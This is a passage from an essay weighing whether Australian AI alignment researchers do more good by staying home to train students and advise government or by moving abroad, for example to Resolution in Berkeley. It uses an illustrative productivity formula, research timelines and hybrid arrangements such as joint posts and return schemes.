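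A published theorem has nearly the same value wherever it was proved. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, so a student in Melbourne will be able to read most of what its Berkeley staff discover. But papers leave out much of what researchers know. Resolution's founders say that choosing which theorems to prove takes judgement, which people acquire through long experience and intensive mentorship. Australian students will have trouble acquiring that judgement if everyone who has it lives overseas.

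### The case for staying

An academic in Australia can reach students who would never apply for an alignment fellowship in California. Liam Carroll, who now builds tools for AI safety assurance, wrote his thesis in Melbourne while Murfet was there. If Murfet had left before then, Carroll might have become a mathematician in another field.

Moving abroad doesn't end a researcher's teaching, and a mentor in Berkeley may get stronger applicants. But Resolution won't replace what Murfet did at Melbourne, because it doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that recruiting experienced researchers may make things harder for beginners, and say they would regret that.

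A researcher who leaves may also be easier to replace overseas than in Australia. A well-known laboratory that fails to hire one Australian will usually hire somebody else, so the move adds only the difference between the two researchers' work. In Australia, Hutter and Murfet apparently had no successors in alignment. This argument is strongest for junior researchers, since many people apply for junior posts. It is weaker for senior researchers, since experienced people who could help start an organisation are one of the field's main shortages, according to Resolution's founders. However, the junior researchers who are easiest to replace abroad would also learn the most by going.

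The Australian government needs technical advice, and the Australian AI Safety Institute can employ only citizens. Before the institute existed, Greg Sadler argued in Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* that having one would make Australia less dependent on others for technical safety work. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who feared that Australia would have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future".

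Ord, an Australian at Oxford, also influences the debate from abroad, as does Janet Egan. She told Walker in August 2026 that people in Australia had repeatedly asked her whether AI was just a bubble, a question she seldom hears in Washington. An expert who visits for a few weeks can help correct that impression. But someone has to be in the country when a minister needs to know within days whether a company's safety claim makes sense. Such advice is useful immediately, while a doctoral student takes years to train.

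It is less clear that the government needs alignment researchers in particular. Merchant wants the Australian AISI to limit itself to national security evaluations, informed by intelligence about what adversaries can do. An expert in cyberattacks would be more useful for that than an expert on AIXI. A specialist in human oversight has more to contribute under the institute's current, broader mandate.

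Australian academics can also criticise AI companies without depending on one for their salary. This independence is valuable, but it is a weak reason to live in Australia because researchers can have it elsewhere. The founders of Resolution, who are putting their main office in Berkeley, considered joining an AI laboratory and decided against it, partly because they expect it to be easier to speak loudly from outside if they discover that alignment is very hard.

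Independence from foreign access rules is a better reason to stay, at least for research on open-weight models that an Australian university has already downloaded, because no order to an American company can remove those copies. It doesn't help researchers who need the newest closed models, and Resolution expects companies to demand strong security before sharing those. Three academics and their students probably can't spread the cost of that security over many projects the way a large non-profit can.

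The last argument for staying is that research in several places will explore more ideas. Resolution's founders think that safety research inside the laboratories has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. One commenter on *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, an online essay about where the effective altruism community should gather, made a similar complaint about people, saying that the San Francisco Bay Area had a "culture bubble" that put its residents out of touch. Another replied that any plausible centre in a rich country would have one.

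Melbourne's use of singular learning theory is good evidence that an original approach can begin far from California. But it was original mainly because of Murfet's expertise in algebraic geometry, which he takes with him to his new job. Distance can protect an unusual idea from fashion, but it can also delay its author from hearing a fatal objection for years. Resolution hopes to protect unusual ideas without isolating researchers by giving its research directors considerable freedom over what their teams study.

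### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a researcher who stays in Australia produces 1 unit of useful alignment research and would produce h units abroad. Let n be the number of extra researchers they would train by staying, after subtracting those they would train abroad, and p the average output of each. Then staying does more for the world if

1 + np > h.

These numbers are invented for illustration. If the researcher would be three times as productive abroad (h = 3) and each extra trainee produces half a unit (p = 0.5), the researcher must train more than four extra people (n > 4) for staying to be better.

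Only people who would otherwise have stayed out of alignment should count fully towards n. If an academic supervises eight students in Sydney, and three would otherwise have worked on the same problems at Oxford, that leaves five. If the academic would have supervised two such people abroad, n falls to three. Similarly, h should be lower if the overseas employer would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, unless that person would do equally useful alignment work elsewhere if not hired.

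Now suppose the research is useful only if it comes within T years, before AI systems become too capable for it to help. A student who starts a four-year doctorate today will have T − 4 years left to work after finishing it. If we don't count the student's work during the doctorate, p falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (T − 4)/T.

| Years in which research is still useful | Output per trainee | Number of trainees n must exceed |
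|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 20 |

No number of new doctoral students would be enough at four years or less. A real supervisor's outlook is worse than the table indicates, because some students start after the first day.

80,000 Hours objects to treating a doctorate as pure delay, since students can do useful work before they graduate. If they produce half as much during the doctorate as they do afterwards, their average output over five years rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The number of students taken on at once, n, must then exceed about 7 instead of 20, which is still a lot.

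Opinions about T differ widely. In its career review, 80,000 Hours thought AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s, about 13 years from now. Resolution's founders say superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. Someone who agrees with the founders has a strong reason to go where they can do the most research now, or to give a government advice it can use this year. Someone who expects to have 20 years should care much more about students.

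Resolution is also betting that AI systems will soon do much of the research. It hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and expects successful automation to require a lot of computing power. If it is right, h could rise steeply for people at well-funded organisations. But its founders aren't confident that automation will work in time, and they expect new ideas to become more valuable if it does. Young researchers with their own ideas might then be worth more than 0.5 each.

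A local group makes leaving less attractive. Suppose each colleague makes the others 20 per cent more productive. In a group of five, each member would produce 1.8 units instead of 1, so going abroad would multiply their output by 1.7 rather than 3. Staying would then be better for the world if each member had three extra trainees instead of five, since 1.8 + 0.5n would exceed 3. Such a group is hard to start because the first person to join a department with no alignment researchers has to decide as if working alone, and may reasonably refuse a post they would accept if four others were already there.

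The least certain number is h. If Kahn and MacGarvie's result for rich countries applied to alignment, h would be about 1, and a single useful trainee would justify staying. Gibson and McKenzie's results and the lack of alignment colleagues in Australia both suggest a higher figure. Nobody has measured h for alignment researchers, so people who agree on everything else could still disagree about whether a student should stay.

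### The world, Australia and the researcher

The formula counts alignment research wherever it happens. If an academic in Canberra trains six people who all leave for London, the formula counts all six in full, even though they add almost nothing to Australia's research capacity. If the goal is to build that capacity, staying is better even for a researcher with no students, because Australia would otherwise lose the researcher too.

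Emigrants can still benefit the country they leave. The University of Auckland's *Taking Issue* (2024) argues that New Zealand's emigrants pass on what they learn and that many return with new skills. The country loses the tax they would have paid, though it also spends less on public services for them. But Gibson and McKenzie doubt that the usual success stories, which are about India and China, apply to small countries. They also describe a study of patents by Indian inventors, which found that, for the average invention, living near another inventor did more than five times as much to spread knowledge as belonging to the same diaspora.

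A researcher's own interests can differ from both. Staying may produce more research in total, but much of it will appear under the students' names. Someone who could produce 3 units of research abroad and 1 at home would give up two-thirds of their output by staying, and probably a good deal of pay. Hesitating over that isn't selfish. If Australia or an international funder wants experienced people to stay and teach, it should expect to pay for it.

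### Arrangements in between

Remote work is the simplest of several arrangements that let people avoid choosing one country for life. Resolution expects some of its researchers to work from Melbourne, despite its founders' preference for sharing a building. A remote post keeps an experienced researcher in Australia and gives them a well-funded employer, but it doesn't create a doctoral place. To supervise students, the researcher would normally also need a university position and an employer willing to spare the time.

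Joint posts can combine advantages of staying and going abroad. Carroll's position at the Gradient Institute, which Timaeus helps to fund, keeps a technical researcher in the country without a university having to create a job. A university could make a similar arrangement with a non-profit, sharing a salary and reserving, say, two days a week for students. Hutter's honorary position at ANU is a weaker version of this. He continued to supervise Catt after moving to DeepMind, which suggests that an absent professor can get existing students through their doctorates, though it doesn't show that one can build a new group. A post shared with an AI company would also need clear rules on publication, since one attraction of an academic post is the freedom to criticise the company.

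Short visits are cheap and can bring in specialists whom no Australian university employs. During the 2025 mathematics programme in Sydney, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute hosted a question session with Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute, who had helped lead the Alignment Project's call for research on learning theory. The British institute has also opened an office in San Francisco to hire people there and work with the American institute, according to UK AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office*. The Australian AISI's annual budget would hardly support a second office, but it could place one or two people with a partner there. Students would benefit only if universities could also take part.

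Going abroad for several years and then returning seems best in theory, because a researcher can train under experienced people and later supervise others. Kahn and MacGarvie found that Fulbright scholars from rich or scientifically strong countries, who had to leave the US after their studies, published and were cited about as much as comparable foreign classmates who could stay, and wrote substantially more papers with authors from their home countries. In Gibson and McKenzie's survey, people who had returned were the main link between local and international researchers, but their own research had no more impact than that of people who had never left. Either much of the benefit of working abroad disappears when people come home, or the most productive emigrants tend not to return.

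Many researchers who go abroad don't come back. Gibson and McKenzie cite a study of chemists who took their first degrees elsewhere and then joined American university departments. Only 5 per cent had returned to the country of their first degree by the end of the study. Australia could attach a return requirement to a scholarship, as the Fulbright programme does, but it would be unfair to make alignment researchers return to a country with no alignment jobs. The Australian Research Council has used incentives before, including the Federation Fellowships, which Kahn and MacGarvie mention as a way of attracting researchers to Australia, but it is about to stop paying senior salaries.

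Non-profits based in Australia can hire without waiting for a university to change its priorities, and they can offer technical work to people who don't want to teach. But they can't award doctorates, and they have the same incentives to move abroad as individual researchers. Australian technology founders are moving to San Francisco for larger investments and to be near the AI laboratories, according to Capital Brief's *Australian AI founders are ditching 'build from anywhere'*. Many donors to alignment non-profits live there too. A commenter on the essay about the Bay Area recalled that MIRI, an alignment non-profit in Berkeley, had considered moving to a cheaper city in Washington State but decided against it because it didn't want to lose the community around it.

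Local training is easier to sustain than a local research institute, since teachers can run it around other jobs. TARA reports that 90 per cent of participants in its first course finished it, and that 15 of the 19 graduates said they had become more motivated to work in AI safety. Of the 2025 graduates TARA later surveyed, 60 per cent had gone on to a fellowship or a job in the field, according to its *One week left*. Some would have done so without the course. Whether those fellowships were in Sydney or Berkeley makes a large difference to Australia but little to the world as a whole. TARA could help to settle the question by publishing where its graduates are working after three years.
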